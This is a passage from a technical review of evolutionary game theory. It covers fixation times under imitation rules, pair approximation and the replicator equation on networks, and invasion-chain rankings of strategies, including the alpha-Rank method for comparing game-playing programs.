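In coexistence games, a population can take far longer to settle. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, proved how much the settling time depends on the network. They used proportional imitation with accumulated payoffs, so learners never copied a neighbour who had earned less. All players updated at the same time in each generation.

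With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, a large ring with a random start almost always ends in universal defection if T > S + 1 and in universal cooperation if T < S + 1. In a prisoner's dilemma T is above S + 1, so defection almost always takes over. The number of generations this takes grows at most linearly with population size, and in many of these games only logarithmically. For some payoffs, a block of four cooperators never disappears, and a large random population almost certainly contains one. When T = S + 1, blocks of both strategies can remain forever, because the individuals at the boundary earn the same and no longer copy each other.

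Cooper and colleagues use these blocks to criticise fixation probabilities, because they describe only what happens to a single newcomer. For some payoffs, a lone cooperator on a ring of defectors always fails, but cooperation takes over if four adjacent cooperators appear together.

On a complete network, three of the four kinds of game studied also settle quickly, but the snowdrift game does not. Suppose the benefit is 4 and the cost is 2, so that R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0. In a population of 100, the two strategies earn the same at 65.7 cooperators. The number of cooperators soon gets close to this value and then fluctuates around it for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Near this value each individual has only a small chance of switching, and a strategy can disappear only if all its remaining players switch at once. In a population of 99, the strategies earn the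 same at exactly 65 cooperators. Everyone then earns 260, so nobody copies anyone and the mixture is permanent.

Under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, a mixed population always settles on one strategy eventually, but this can take a very long time. At β = 1, a well-mixed population of 100 playing this snowdrift game takes about 7 billion steps, or 70 million turns as learner for each individual. On a ring that starts with 50 cooperators side by side, it takes only about 22,000 steps. The ring is faster because cooperators at a boundary earn 0.5 more than the defectors beside them, however many cooperators there are, until only one defector is left, so no balance point keeps the population mixed. Altrock and colleagues likewise found coexistence games on the ring in which the time to fixation grows only as a power of population size, although they used other updating rules.

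Strategies can coexist for a long time even on a ring. In the donation game from the first table, two adjacent defectors among four cooperators can persist for an average of 66,000 steps under death-birth updating at β = 10. When either defector updates, it almost always copies the other defector rather than its cooperating neighbor, because the other defector earns more.

### What an observer would see

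In the well-mixed snowdrift game with 100 individuals and β = 1, a lone cooperator among defectors eventually takes over with probability 86%, while a lone defector among cooperators does so with probability about 3 in 10²¹. Selection therefore favours cooperation by both tests from the first section. Yet a lone defector has a 63% chance of spreading to about a third of the population, and defection then stays near that level for billions of steps. At a random moment, the population would probably contain both strategies.

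Fixation probabilities only predict how much time a population spends cooperating if newcomers are rare enough, which here means fewer than one every several billion steps. If they appear more often, the long-run average share of each strategy is a better measure. Fu and colleagues calculated these shares for death-birth updating on scale-free networks with occasional mutations, accumulated payoffs and b/c = 2. Cooperators made up 49.5% of the population under very weak selection and 12.3% under strong selection. Selection works against cooperation in both cases, but defectors are clearly more common only when selection is strong.

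### When stronger selection slows takeover

*The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) describes cases in which strengthening selection at first increases a better strategy's conditional takeover time, the average time it takes to spread through the population when it succeeds. In one example, a lone defector starts in a well-mixed population of 20 under the Moran process. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a defector gets 5 against a cooperator, who loses 0.1. Takeover takes 380 steps on average under neutral drift and about 4% longer at the selection strength where it is slowest. Above a selection strength of β = 0.07, it is faster than under neutral drift, and in the limit of strong selection it takes 71 steps.

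A lone defector in this game earns about 4.1 more than the cooperators, but when one cooperator is left, the defectors' advantage is only about 0.4. The first stage of the defectors' spread therefore speeds up, while the last remains close to neutral drift.

The slowdown also has a statistical cause, because the conditional time leaves out failed runs. Suppose a newcomer's strategy must grow from one individual to four, and every step adds or removes one with equal probability. Successful runs take 5 steps on average. If selection protects the last remaining individual, so that the strategy always grows from one to two, and nothing else changes, successful runs take 9 steps on average. The average rises because runs that would have ended in extinction now continue, can return to one individual several times, and eventually count as successes.

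According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, the conditional time in a well-mixed population under weak selection depends on the payoffs only through R + P − S − T. This quantity is negative when a strategy's advantage shrinks as it spreads, which slows takeover. In the donation game it is zero, so weak selection leaves the conditional time unchanged to first order. The unconditional time depends on how well the newcomer does while it is rare, and an early advantage lengthens this time because fewer newcomers disappear immediately.

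In a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, the slowdown occurs mainly in small populations. The range of β that produces it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and Altrock and colleagues report that this also holds for imitation processes. When small populations play coexistence games, the time to settle can rise, fall and rise again as β grows.

Networks can produce the effect even when the advantage is fixed. *Fixation times on directed graphs* (Brewster, Nowak and Tkadlec, 2023) examines birth-death updating on all 83 networks of four individuals in which a strategy can reach everyone from any position, including networks with one-way ties. For 182 of the 332 combinations of network and starting position, takeover was slower when the newcomer had a slight advantage than when it had none. On a star with the newcomer at a leaf, takeover time increased until the newcomer's fitness was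 about 2.3% higher than the residents'.

If all ties run both ways, the time to takeover for a strategy with a fixed advantage grows at most as a power of the population size N, but with one-way ties it can grow exponentially. Brewster and colleagues give an example with four columns of individuals, in which each strategy can advance only through a column where the other has more ties leading in. The time grows exponentially with N when the newcomers have a fitness advantage of 10%, but only as a power of N when they are 100 times as fit. Brewster and colleagues also prove that a large enough advantage makes takeover fast on every network, although their general guarantee requires the newcomers to be at least N² times as fit. They provide an easily computed upper limit on the takeover time, which researchers can use to decide whether a simulation is practical.

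### Copying the best neighbour

If copying involves no chance, a population may never settle. Under Nowak and May's rule, everyone copies the highest scorer in their neighbourhood at the same moment, so each arrangement has only one successor. Since a finite network has finitely many arrangements, the population must eventually stop changing or enter a repeating cycle.

Epperlein and Švígler (2018), in *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs*, proved that such cycles can have any length. They used averaged payoffs and covered the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and two other kinds of game. In all four, players do better when their partner cooperates. For any such payoffs without ties, and any number of steps, there is a network and a starting arrangement of strategies that returns to itself after exactly that many steps.

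For games in which mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator, their network contains a long ladder of groups. Cooperation starts in the middle group, where neighbours who always cooperate maintain it, and spreads outwards by one group on each side per step. Some defectors have ties to every group on the ladder, so their average payoff rises as cooperation spreads. Once the last groups have switched, these defectors have a higher average payoff than any cooperator on the ladder. In the next step, every group except the middle one copies them, and the cycle begins again.

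The theorem concerns networks built to produce long cycles, so it does not show how common such cycles are on ordinary networks. The cycles also depend on updating without chance. Under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, the same network would eventually reach universal cooperation or defection. Epperlein and Švígler also constructed arbitrarily long cycles on trees, where only one path connects any two individuals, so long cycles do not require closed loops of ties.

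## Equations for large populations and changing ties

Pairwise comparison always involves chance, but in a very large population the randomness in individual copying decisions averages out, so an equation can describe how the share of each strategy changes.

### Averaging out the luck

Let x be the share of A-players in a large well-mixed population, and Δ their payoff advantage over B-players. In one time step, a B-player considers copying an A-player with probability x(1 − x), and the reverse is equally likely. The chance of gaining an A-player minus the chance of losing one is therefore

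x(1 − x) × [1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) − 1/(1 + exp(βΔ))] = x(1 − x) × tanh(βΔ/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each gain or loss changes x by 1/N. If one unit of time is N steps, so that everyone is the learner once on average, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(βΔ/2)

Traulsen and colleagues derived this equation in the paper that introduced the term "pairwise comparison". They add a random term of size √(x(1 − x)/N) for finite populations. If half the population cooperates in the donation game, with c = 1 and β = 0.1, cooperation falls by about 1.25 percentage points per unit of time. Random fluctuations over the same period have a standard deviation of 5 points in a population of 100, but only 0.05 points in a population of a million.

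Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018), in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*, show that the probability of a well-mixed population straying from the equation's path by more than a given amount within a fixed period falls exponentially with population size. This result does not extend to very long periods. In one of their examples, strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 whenever strategy 1's share is below 3/4, except at exactly 1/4, where the two tie. According to the equation, a share that starts below 1/4 settles at 1/4. In simulations of 2,500 and 25,000 individuals, chance soon carried the share past 1/4, and it then stayed near 3/4. The equation also leaves out the eventual loss of one strategy in a coexistence game.

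### When copying gives the replicator equation

The best-known equation in evolutionary game theory is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. A strategy grows in proportion to its share and to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

dx_i/dt = x_i × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff)

With two strategies, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. When β is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, so Fermi copying gives the same equation with the rate of change multiplied by β/2. The table shows how long cooperation takes to fall from 90% to 10% in the donation game with c = 1.

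| β | Fermi copying | Replicator equation with the factor β/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

At β = 10, nearly every cooperator that compares itself with a defector copies it, and cooperators cannot switch to defection faster than these comparisons occur.

With two strategies, only the speed differs. With more, the direction can differ too. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) derives the expected change under Fermi copying for any number of strategies, which in a large population gives

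dx_i/dt = x_i × Σ_j x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2)

Suppose half the population earns 0, 40% earn 1 and 10% earn 10. The average is 1.4, so the strategy earning 1 declines under the replicator equation. It grows under Fermi copying at β = 1, because its players meet worse-off individuals five times as often as better-off ones, and a payoff gap of 9 has only about twice the effect of a gap of 1.

Some other copying rules give the replicator equation exactly. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert prove this for linear copying at any selection strength in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (2005). In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024), Fontanari shows that proportional imitation also gives it, even if individuals compare their payoffs from a single game with a random partner. The Fermi function does not, as both Fontanari and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*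 (2010) point out, although the 2010 paper recovers the same form under weak selection.

The difference is larger when players compare payoffs from a single game. Suppose A-players always earn 1, while B-players earn 10 from each other and nothing from A-players. If 80% of the population plays A, B-players earn 2 on average and spread under proportional imitation. Under Fermi copying at β = 1 they decline, because most of them earned nothing and the few who earned 10 are hardly more likely to be copied than if they had earned half as much.

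The Moran process leads to a version of the replicator equation in which the rate of change is divided by average fitness. In a single population with two strategies, this division changes only the speed of evolution. It matters more when two populations play against each other, as in a game between males and females in which each sex's best strategy depends on what the other sex does. Under linear copying, the infinite-population equation gives cycles of constant size, but Traulsen and colleagues found that in finite populations the cycles grow. Under the Moran process, the cycles shrink in large populations and grow in populations below a critical size.

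### Keeping track of neighbours

On a network, a cooperator's neighbours are more likely to cooperate than a random member of the population. Pair approximation accounts for this by tracking how often each pair of strategies occurs among neighbours, as well as each strategy's overall share. It assumes that, given an individual's strategy, its neighbours' strategies are independent of one another.

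Under weak selection, the overall shares change slowly, while the local arrangement quickly settles into the pattern that neutral drift would produce. Let r measure how much more alike neighbours are than random pairs, where 0 means no more alike and 1 means always the same. By the assumption above, the value for individuals two steps apart is r². When a learner copies someone, it copies a given neighbour with probability 1/k, and the two then match. Otherwise it copies another neighbour, who is two steps from the given one. The pattern is therefore stable when

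r = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r²

One solution is r = 1, a uniform population. The other is r = 1/(k − 1). The probability that a random neighbour of a j-player uses strategy i is then

q_i|j = x_i × (k − 2)/(k − 1) + (1/(k − 1) if i = j, otherwise 0)

In the donation game with k = 4 and half the population cooperating, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average two cooperators among its three other neighbours. The defector has only one among its other three, but it also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so each has two cooperating neighbours out of four. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator's average payoff per neighbour is 1.5 and the defector's is 2.5.

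The benefits cancel in this way at any share of cooperators and any degree above 2, so the defector's lead is always c. With averaged payoffs, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = −(βc/2) × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × x(1 − x)

For k = 4, cooperation declines two thirds as fast as in a well-mixed population, because a third fewer ties join a cooperator to a defector. At β = 0.1, cooperation takes 132 units of time to fall from 90% to 10%, instead of 88. In the exact results for finite networks, b slightly hurts cooperators, but this effect becomes negligible as the population grows.

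### The replicator equation on regular networks

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, used pair approximation to show that moving a game onto a large regular network has the same effect as changing its payoffs. Let a_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. Under weak selection, the shares follow the ordinary replicator equation once we add to each a_ij the amount

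b_ij = (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2)

This formula applies to both pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, which are equivalent in this approximation. For death-birth updating, the amount is

b_ij = [(k + 1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (k + 1)a_jj]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

Death-birth updating gives k + 1 times as much weight to what each strategy earns against itself as to what the two earn against each other, while pairwise comparison weights them equally. Both corrections disappear as k grows.

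For the donation game with k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators still earn 4 each and two defectors nothing. The other payoffs change:

| | Cooperator against defector | Defector against cooperator | Cooperators' overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Pairwise comparison | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Death-birth updating | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Ohtsuki and Nowak leave out a constant that only changes the timescale. Restoring it gives the rate calculated above, so the lead of −2 does not mean that cooperation disappears twice as fast.

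In other games, the network can change the outcome even under pairwise comparison. In the snowdrift game, the network raises the long-run share of cooperators if b/c is above 1.5 and lowers it otherwise. With a benefit of 4, a cost of 2 and k = 4, the share rises from 67% to 83%. With a benefit of 2.5 and the same cost and k, it falls from 33% to 17%. Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 simulations that spatial structure can reduce cooperation in this game. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider their own result qualitatively consistent with that finding, though the simulations did not use weak selection.

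In coordination games, the correction for pairwise comparison always helps the risk-dominant strategy, while the correction for death-birth updating can help the other strategy. In the earlier example with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, B is risk-dominant. A takes over a well-mixed population if its initial share is above 67%. With k = 4, this threshold rises to 83% under pairwise comparison and falls to 43% under death-birth updating.

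### Where pair approximation breaks down

The method requires k to be greater than 2. On a ring, where k = 2, the formula for r gives 1, which would mean that neighbours never differ. The method also assumes a network without loops. Large random regular networks come close to this, because short loops become rare as the network grows. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) calls the approximation very good when clustering is negligible.

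Grids have many short loops. *Evolutionary games on graphs* compares pair approximation with simulations of three strategies that beat each other in a cycle on a square grid. The approximation gives a probability of 0.185 that two neighbours both hold a particular strategy, while the simulations give 0.246. Pair approximation also wrongly implies that an even mixture of the three is unstable. Tracking blocks of four or nine positions instead of pairs corrects this second error.

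Selection must be weak enough for the local arrangement to stay close to that of neutral drift, but strong enough to change the overall shares faster than drift does. For death-birth updating, Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, requires a selection strength far below 1 but far above 1/N. Chen then proves, without pair approximation, that the shares follow a replicator equation on many large networks, including some with unequal degrees and some with loops. Ohtsuki and Nowak had conjectured that their equation would also hold on many irregular networks if the average degree replaced k. Chen confirms the general form of the equation, but its constants depend on the network in a more complicated way, and the role of the average degree remains open.

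### Ties that respond to behaviour

People can also strengthen or weaken their ties in response to how others behave. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) studies an extreme case in which ties adjust almost instantly. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the weight of a tie is the average of the two individuals' levels. A tie therefore has weight 1 between two full cooperators, 1/2 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors.

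The rule makes cooperators popular with everyone. Full defectors have no ties to each other, so all their partners cooperate at least partly. Russell and colleagues call this network assortative, although the term usually means that similar individuals associate with each other.

Individuals add up their payoffs over all their ties. Instead of switching strategy outright, each moves gradually towards its neighbours' levels, with the Fermi function giving more weight to those who earn more. In a large population with average level m, an individual at level x moves at speed

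V(x) = [average of (y² − x²) × p(x, y) over everyone's level y]/(x + m)

where

p(x, y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(y − x)[(b − c)m − c(x + y)]))

If μ(x) is the density of individuals at level x, the population changes according to

∂μ/∂t = −∂(μV)/∂x

Russell and colleagues prove that everyone eventually reaches the same level, which lies within the range of the starting levels. That level depends on whether b is above 3c, because when everyone is close to m, the square brackets equal approximately (b − 3c)m. A slightly more cooperative individual therefore earns more than the others if b > 3c.

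If the population starts with only full cooperators and full defectors, the cooperators initially earn more when their share exceeds c/(b − c), which is one quarter for b = 5 and c = 1. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation then never falls if b is at least 3c and the cooperators' starting share is no more than 1 − c/(b − c). This upper limit seems to be needed only for their proof, since cooperators also earn more above it. Within these limits, the final level of cooperation approaches 1 as β grows.

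Some of the increase in cooperation doesn't depend on payoffs. At β = 0, a population that starts half cooperating ends at a cooperation level of 0.61, because cooperators have stronger ties and so more influence. The payoff advantage depends on individuals adding up their payoffs over all their ties. If they averaged them instead, being more cooperative would always lower an individual's payoff, because it would strengthen ties to defectors proportionally more than ties to cooperators.

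Russell and colleagues also let each individual's level change randomly, with strength σ, which adds the term (σ²/2) × ∂²μ/∂x² to the equation. The population then keeps a spread of levels and can move beyond its starting range. In their numerical solutions with σ² = 0.01, levels centre near 0.8 when b is at least 3c, whatever the selection strength. When b is lower, the distribution peaks at roughly 1/√(β(3c − b)). For b = 2 and c = 1, this is 0.45 at β = 5 and 0.2 at β = 25. On a complete network with fixed ties, the population ends up close to full defection.

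The simulations of individuals agree with the theory only in a general way. With 11 individuals, they show more cooperation when ties change quickly than on a complete network, but they do not measure how closely a finite population follows the equation. The proof that a steady distribution exists requires σ² to be above 4, which is 400 times the value in the numerical solutions, so the evidence for lasting cooperation under mild noise is numerical.

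### Learning between fixed communities

Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020), in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, keep the ties fixed and divide a very large population into communities. Payoffs depend on the strategy mix of the whole population, and the network determines only who learns from whom. If x_ih is the share of the population that lives in community h and plays strategy i, then

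dx_ih/dt = Σ_j Σ_k W_hk × (x_jh x_ik f_ji − x_ih x_jk f_ij)

Here W_hk is the rate at which members of community h meet members of community k, and f_ij, which can be the Fermi function, is the rate at which an i-player copies a j-player it has met. The first term counts members of h who adopt strategy i, and the second counts those who give it up.

In the donation game, defectors earn c more than cooperators in every community because everyone receives the same benefits. Cooperation therefore dies out everywhere if the communities are connected and learning runs equally in both directions. Cooperators cannot gain from clustering, as they can on other networks, or from attracting stronger ties, as they do in Russell and colleagues' model.

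Como and colleagues prove a more general result for potential games, in which a single function of the population's strategy mix determines all payoff differences. Copying never lowers the value of this function. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can earn more by switching strategies. If all strategies are present at the start, and every Nash equilibrium is isolated and includes all strategies, the population converges to one of them. Under Fermi copying, every community also ends up with the same mix, because people continue to copy each other when payoffs are equal. Under proportional imitation, people stop copying when payoffs are equal, so communities can keep different mixes. Rock-paper-scissors is not a potential game, and in simulations with two communities the shares of its strategies kept oscillating.

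One-way learning can preserve a strategy that always earns less. In one example, 70% of the population lives in a community that learns only from its own members, all of whom play the worse strategy. The other 30% learn from both communities, but they meet each member of the larger community at a fifth of the rate at which they meet each member of their own. Although learners copy the better strategy at twice the rate of the worse one, 47% of the smaller community continues to play the worse strategy.

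## Ranking strategies by which can invade which

The equations in the previous section describe strategies that are all present from the start. If new strategies appear very rarely, the population moves between states in which everyone uses the same strategy, as in the first section's comparison of cooperation and defection. Researchers can then rank any number of strategies by the share of time the population spends in each state.

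With two strategies, the ranking needs only the ratio of their fixation probabilities. In the earlier donation game with ten individuals, b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators trail defectors by 1.33 in each of the nine mixed states, so under the Fermi function

ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(−12β)

At β = 0.1 the ratio is 0.30, so cooperation prevails 23% of the time (0.30/1.30). The share is 47% at β = 0.01 and 0.0006% at β = 1.

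### The chain of invasions

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that a similar calculation works for any number of strategies:

1. For each pair of strategies i and j, find ρ_ij, the chance that a single j-player takes over a population of i-players.
2. Multiply it by μ_ij, the relative rate at which j-players appear among i-players. This gives the probability of moving from "all play i" to "all play j".
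3. Arrange these probabilities in a table with one row and one column per strategy, and fill in the diagonal so that each row adds up to 1.
4. Find the shares of time at which each strategy gains as often as it loses.

As mutations become rarer, the fraction of time the population spends in each uniform state approaches these shares. If mutations occur with a small probability ε, two strategies are present together for a share of time proportional to ε, and three or more for much less. The ranking therefore depends only on contests between two strategies.

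With three strategies and equal mutation rates, the share of strategy 1 is proportional to

ρ_21 ρ_31 + ρ_32 ρ_21 + ρ_23 ρ_31

Each term represents one way strategy 1 can replace both of the others. In the second term, for example, strategy 2 replaces strategy 3 and strategy 1 replaces strategy 2. Swapping the labels gives the expressions for the other two strategies.

The theorem requires that a single mutant can overturn every uniform state, with at most one exception. If there is an exception, the population ends up there permanently. Fudenberg and Imhof give the example of a ring with an odd number of players who choose the best reply to their two neighbours in a coordination game. A single mutant can displace the other strategy but not the risk-dominant one, so the risk-dominant strategy prevails 100% of the time. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*,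 gave a different proof and extended the result to a wider class of copying processes.

### Tit-for-tat, its invaders and theirs

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to what its partner did before. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous one. Suppose it competes with two simpler strategies, always cooperate and always defect. Each round is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. The payoffs per round to the player named on the left are:

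| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Games last ten rounds on average, and tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first. In a population of ten, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 0.13 less than the defectors, but two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.07 more. Tit-for-tat always cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so a single player of either strategy can take over a population of the other only by neutral drift, with probability 1/10.

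If a newcomer is equally likely to have either of the two missing strategies, each newcomer changes the state of the population with the following probabilities:

| β | Everyone now plays | Next: always cooperate | Next: tit-for-tat | Next: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always cooperate | 0.865 | 0.050 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | Tit-for-tat | 0.050 | 0.918 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | Always defect | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.916 |
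| 1 | Always cooperate | 0.582 | 0.050 | 0.368 |
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | Always defect | 0.000002 | 0.101 | 0.899 |

At β = 1, the population almost always cycles through three strategies. Tit-for-tat replaces always defect, always cooperate replaces tit-for-tat by drift, and always defect replaces always cooperate. The average number of newcomers before a population is replaced is about 10 for defectors, about 20 for tit-for-tat players, and only 2.4 for unconditional cooperators. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* describes the same cycle in a model that slightly lowers tit-for-tat's payoff because the strategy is more complicated.

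Mistakes can also speed up the middle step. When one tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the two can retaliate against each other for many rounds. Unconditional cooperators avoid this, so they have a selective advantage when they invade tit-for-tat in the model of *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. Tit-for-tat takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, only slightly above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant.

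The next table gives the share of time for which each strategy prevails in the error-free game.

| β | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 22.1% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 58.3% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The ranking of the three strategies is the same from β = 0.1 to β = 10 but changes at higher β. Under very strong selection, the first tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors earns slightly less than they do, which is enough to stop nearly every invasion by tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators still replace tit-for-tat by drift, and defectors still replace unconditional cooperators, so the population gets stuck in defection.

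Population size can change the ranking too. Fudenberg and Imhof apply the Moran process to three strategies, each of which is the best reply to itself. In a population of 10, the first prevails 72% of the time and the third 22%, but in a population of 50, the third prevails 92% of the time.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, in which people respond to how a partner has treated them. Under indirect reciprocity, they also respond to how the partner has treated others. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) compares the two in a single model.

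Each player regards every other player as good or bad, and cooperates only with those it regards as good. Four numbers describe its strategy:

- y is the probability of regarding a stranger as good.
- p is the probability of regarding someone as good after they cooperate.
- q is the probability of regarding someone as good after they defect.
- λ is the probability of taking account of an interaction between two other people. It is 0 for direct reciprocity and 1 for indirect reciprocity.

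Players in a well-mixed population of 50 copy each other by pairwise comparison using the Fermi function, except that with probability μ the learner switches to a random new strategy. In the main comparison, b = 5, c = 1, β = 10, mutations are rare, and nobody misperceives anyone's actions. Schmid and colleagues introduced 20 million new strategies and recorded which ones prevailed.

Populations spent nearly all their time close to either the always-defect strategy or a strategy that rewards cooperation (p near 1). The table gives the share of time near the cooperative strategies.

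| Chance that a pair meets again | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 75.3% |

An equilibrium analysis alone would leave out much of this. A cooperative strategy of direct reciprocity is a Nash equilibrium once the chance of meeting again is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. For indirect reciprocity, the paper's formula gives a threshold of only 0.005. Both kinds of reciprocity can therefore sustain cooperation when the chance is 1/2, but with direct reciprocity the population mostly defects because defectors are so hard to invade.

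When pairs meet only a few times, indirect reciprocity has an advantage over direct reciprocity because news of a defection reaches everyone, which limits what defectors can earn. But players judge what others did without considering whom they did it to. A cooperator who refuses to help a defector can therefore look bad to other cooperators, so cooperators earn high payoffs only once they are common. When pairs meet many times, direct reciprocity limits defectors just as well without this problem.

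When players could use either direct or indirect reciprocity, their behavior depended on how likely a pair was to meet again and how often observations were wrong. With a 90% chance of meeting again and errors in 0.1% of observations, cooperation evolved mainly through indirect reciprocity. With a 99.9% chance and errors in 1% of observations, players relied mainly on their own experience, which is direct reciprocity. With a 30% chance and errors in 10% of observations, they defected.

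These results depend on the selection strength β and the mutation rate μ. In the first of these three cases, the cooperation rate was 53.4% at β = 1, 77.3% at β = 10 and 61.5% at β = 100. Stronger selection made populations either very cooperative or very uncooperative, and the share of uncooperative ones grew faster. More frequent mutation had little effect on direct reciprocity, but cooperation through indirect reciprocity fell quickly once there was about one mutation per generation, or μ = 0.02 in a population of 50. With many strategies present, cooperators seldom became common enough to do well.

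### Ranking artificial agents

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) used the invasion chain to compare game-playing programs. Their method, *α-Rank*, treats each program as a strategy and its results against the others as payoffs. They tested it on versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, simulated football players and poker strategies.

A simple league table works badly when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Nash equilibrium can handle circles, but it is hard to compute in general, and a game may have several. α-Rank always gives a single set of scores. Each strategy's score is the share of time the invasion chain spends on it, which is one third for each strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

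When a game's players have different roles, the method gives each role its own population. A state of the chain specifies which program each population uses, and only one population changes at a time. Members of the same population never play each other, so a newcomer's payoff advantage stays the same as it spreads. Its chance of taking over therefore follows the earlier formula for a fixed advantage under pairwise comparison, with α in place of β.

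Suppose that, in a population of 50, the newcomer wins 60% of its games and the current program wins 50%, an advantage of 0.1. At α = 1, the newcomer takes over with probability 9.6%. If the roles were reversed, the weaker program would take over with probability 0.07%. At α = 100, the stronger program practically always takes over and the weaker one practically never does.

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a large α. As α approaches infinity, the dynamics depend only on which changes of program improve a player's result, and the population ends up in a set of states that no such change can leave. They call the movement within such a set a Markov-Conley chain. There can be several of these sets, so α must stay finite to allow some movement between them. To choose α, they start with a small value and increase it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

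This stopping rule can fail. In the tit-for-tat example, the ranking stays the same as β rises from 0.1 to 10, but changes at higher values.

For a symmetric game between two players, α-Rank can use a single population, but it then compares only what two strategies earn against each other and ignores what each earns against itself. In games such as Go, where one side's win is the other's loss, this only rescales α. When players can gain by cooperating, it can change the ranking. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, a defector earns 0.4 more than the tit-for-tat player it meets. With α = 1 and a population of ten, the single-population version therefore gives always defect a score of 98% and tit-for-tat 2%, compared with 28% and 64% in the full invasion chain.

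A large α also makes the ranking sensitive to small errors in the results. A program that wins 51% of its games against another on average will lose a match of 1,000 games about a quarter of the time, and as α goes to infinity, that loss would reverse the direction of invasion between them. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) studies this problem, noting that researchers rarely know the true payoffs and have to estimate them from samples.

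α-Rank is also hard to apply to large games. Its computing time grows only as a power of the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of roles. With ten programs per role, three roles give 1,000 states and ten roles give 10 billion. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimisation to handle larger problems. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies α-Rank to combinations of players' policies in games that unfold over time.

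### How rare mutations are, and which ones occur

The chain assumes that one contest ends before the next begins. This can be unrealistic when two strategies coexist for a long time, as in the earlier snowdrift example.

Even when mutations are rare, their relative rates affect the ranking. In the donation game with ten individuals, cooperation would prevail half the time if new cooperators appeared 3.3 times as often as new defectors at β = 0.1, or about 163,000 times as often at β = 1. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) shows that unequal mutation rates can offset any disadvantage in a two-strategy game, as long as selection isn't infinitely strong.

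A strategy can rank first because its players rarely experiment. In Fudenberg and Imhof's three-strategy example, with a population of 10, the second strategy prevails 6% of the time. If its players experiment a hundredth as often as before, that share rises to 87%, even though all payoffs and takeover chances stay the same.

García and Traulsen also studied how results depend on which strategies can mutate into which others. They used the eight strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that consist of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of selection strengths. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, always defect overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength.

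When each mutation changes only one instruction, tit-for-tat can't appear directly among defectors, because it differs from always defect in both its opening move and its reply to cooperation. An intermediate strategy has to spread first. Always cooperate differs from tit-for-tat in only one instruction, so it can still replace tit-for-tat directly, which is the first step back towards defection.

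### Which strategies the researcher includes

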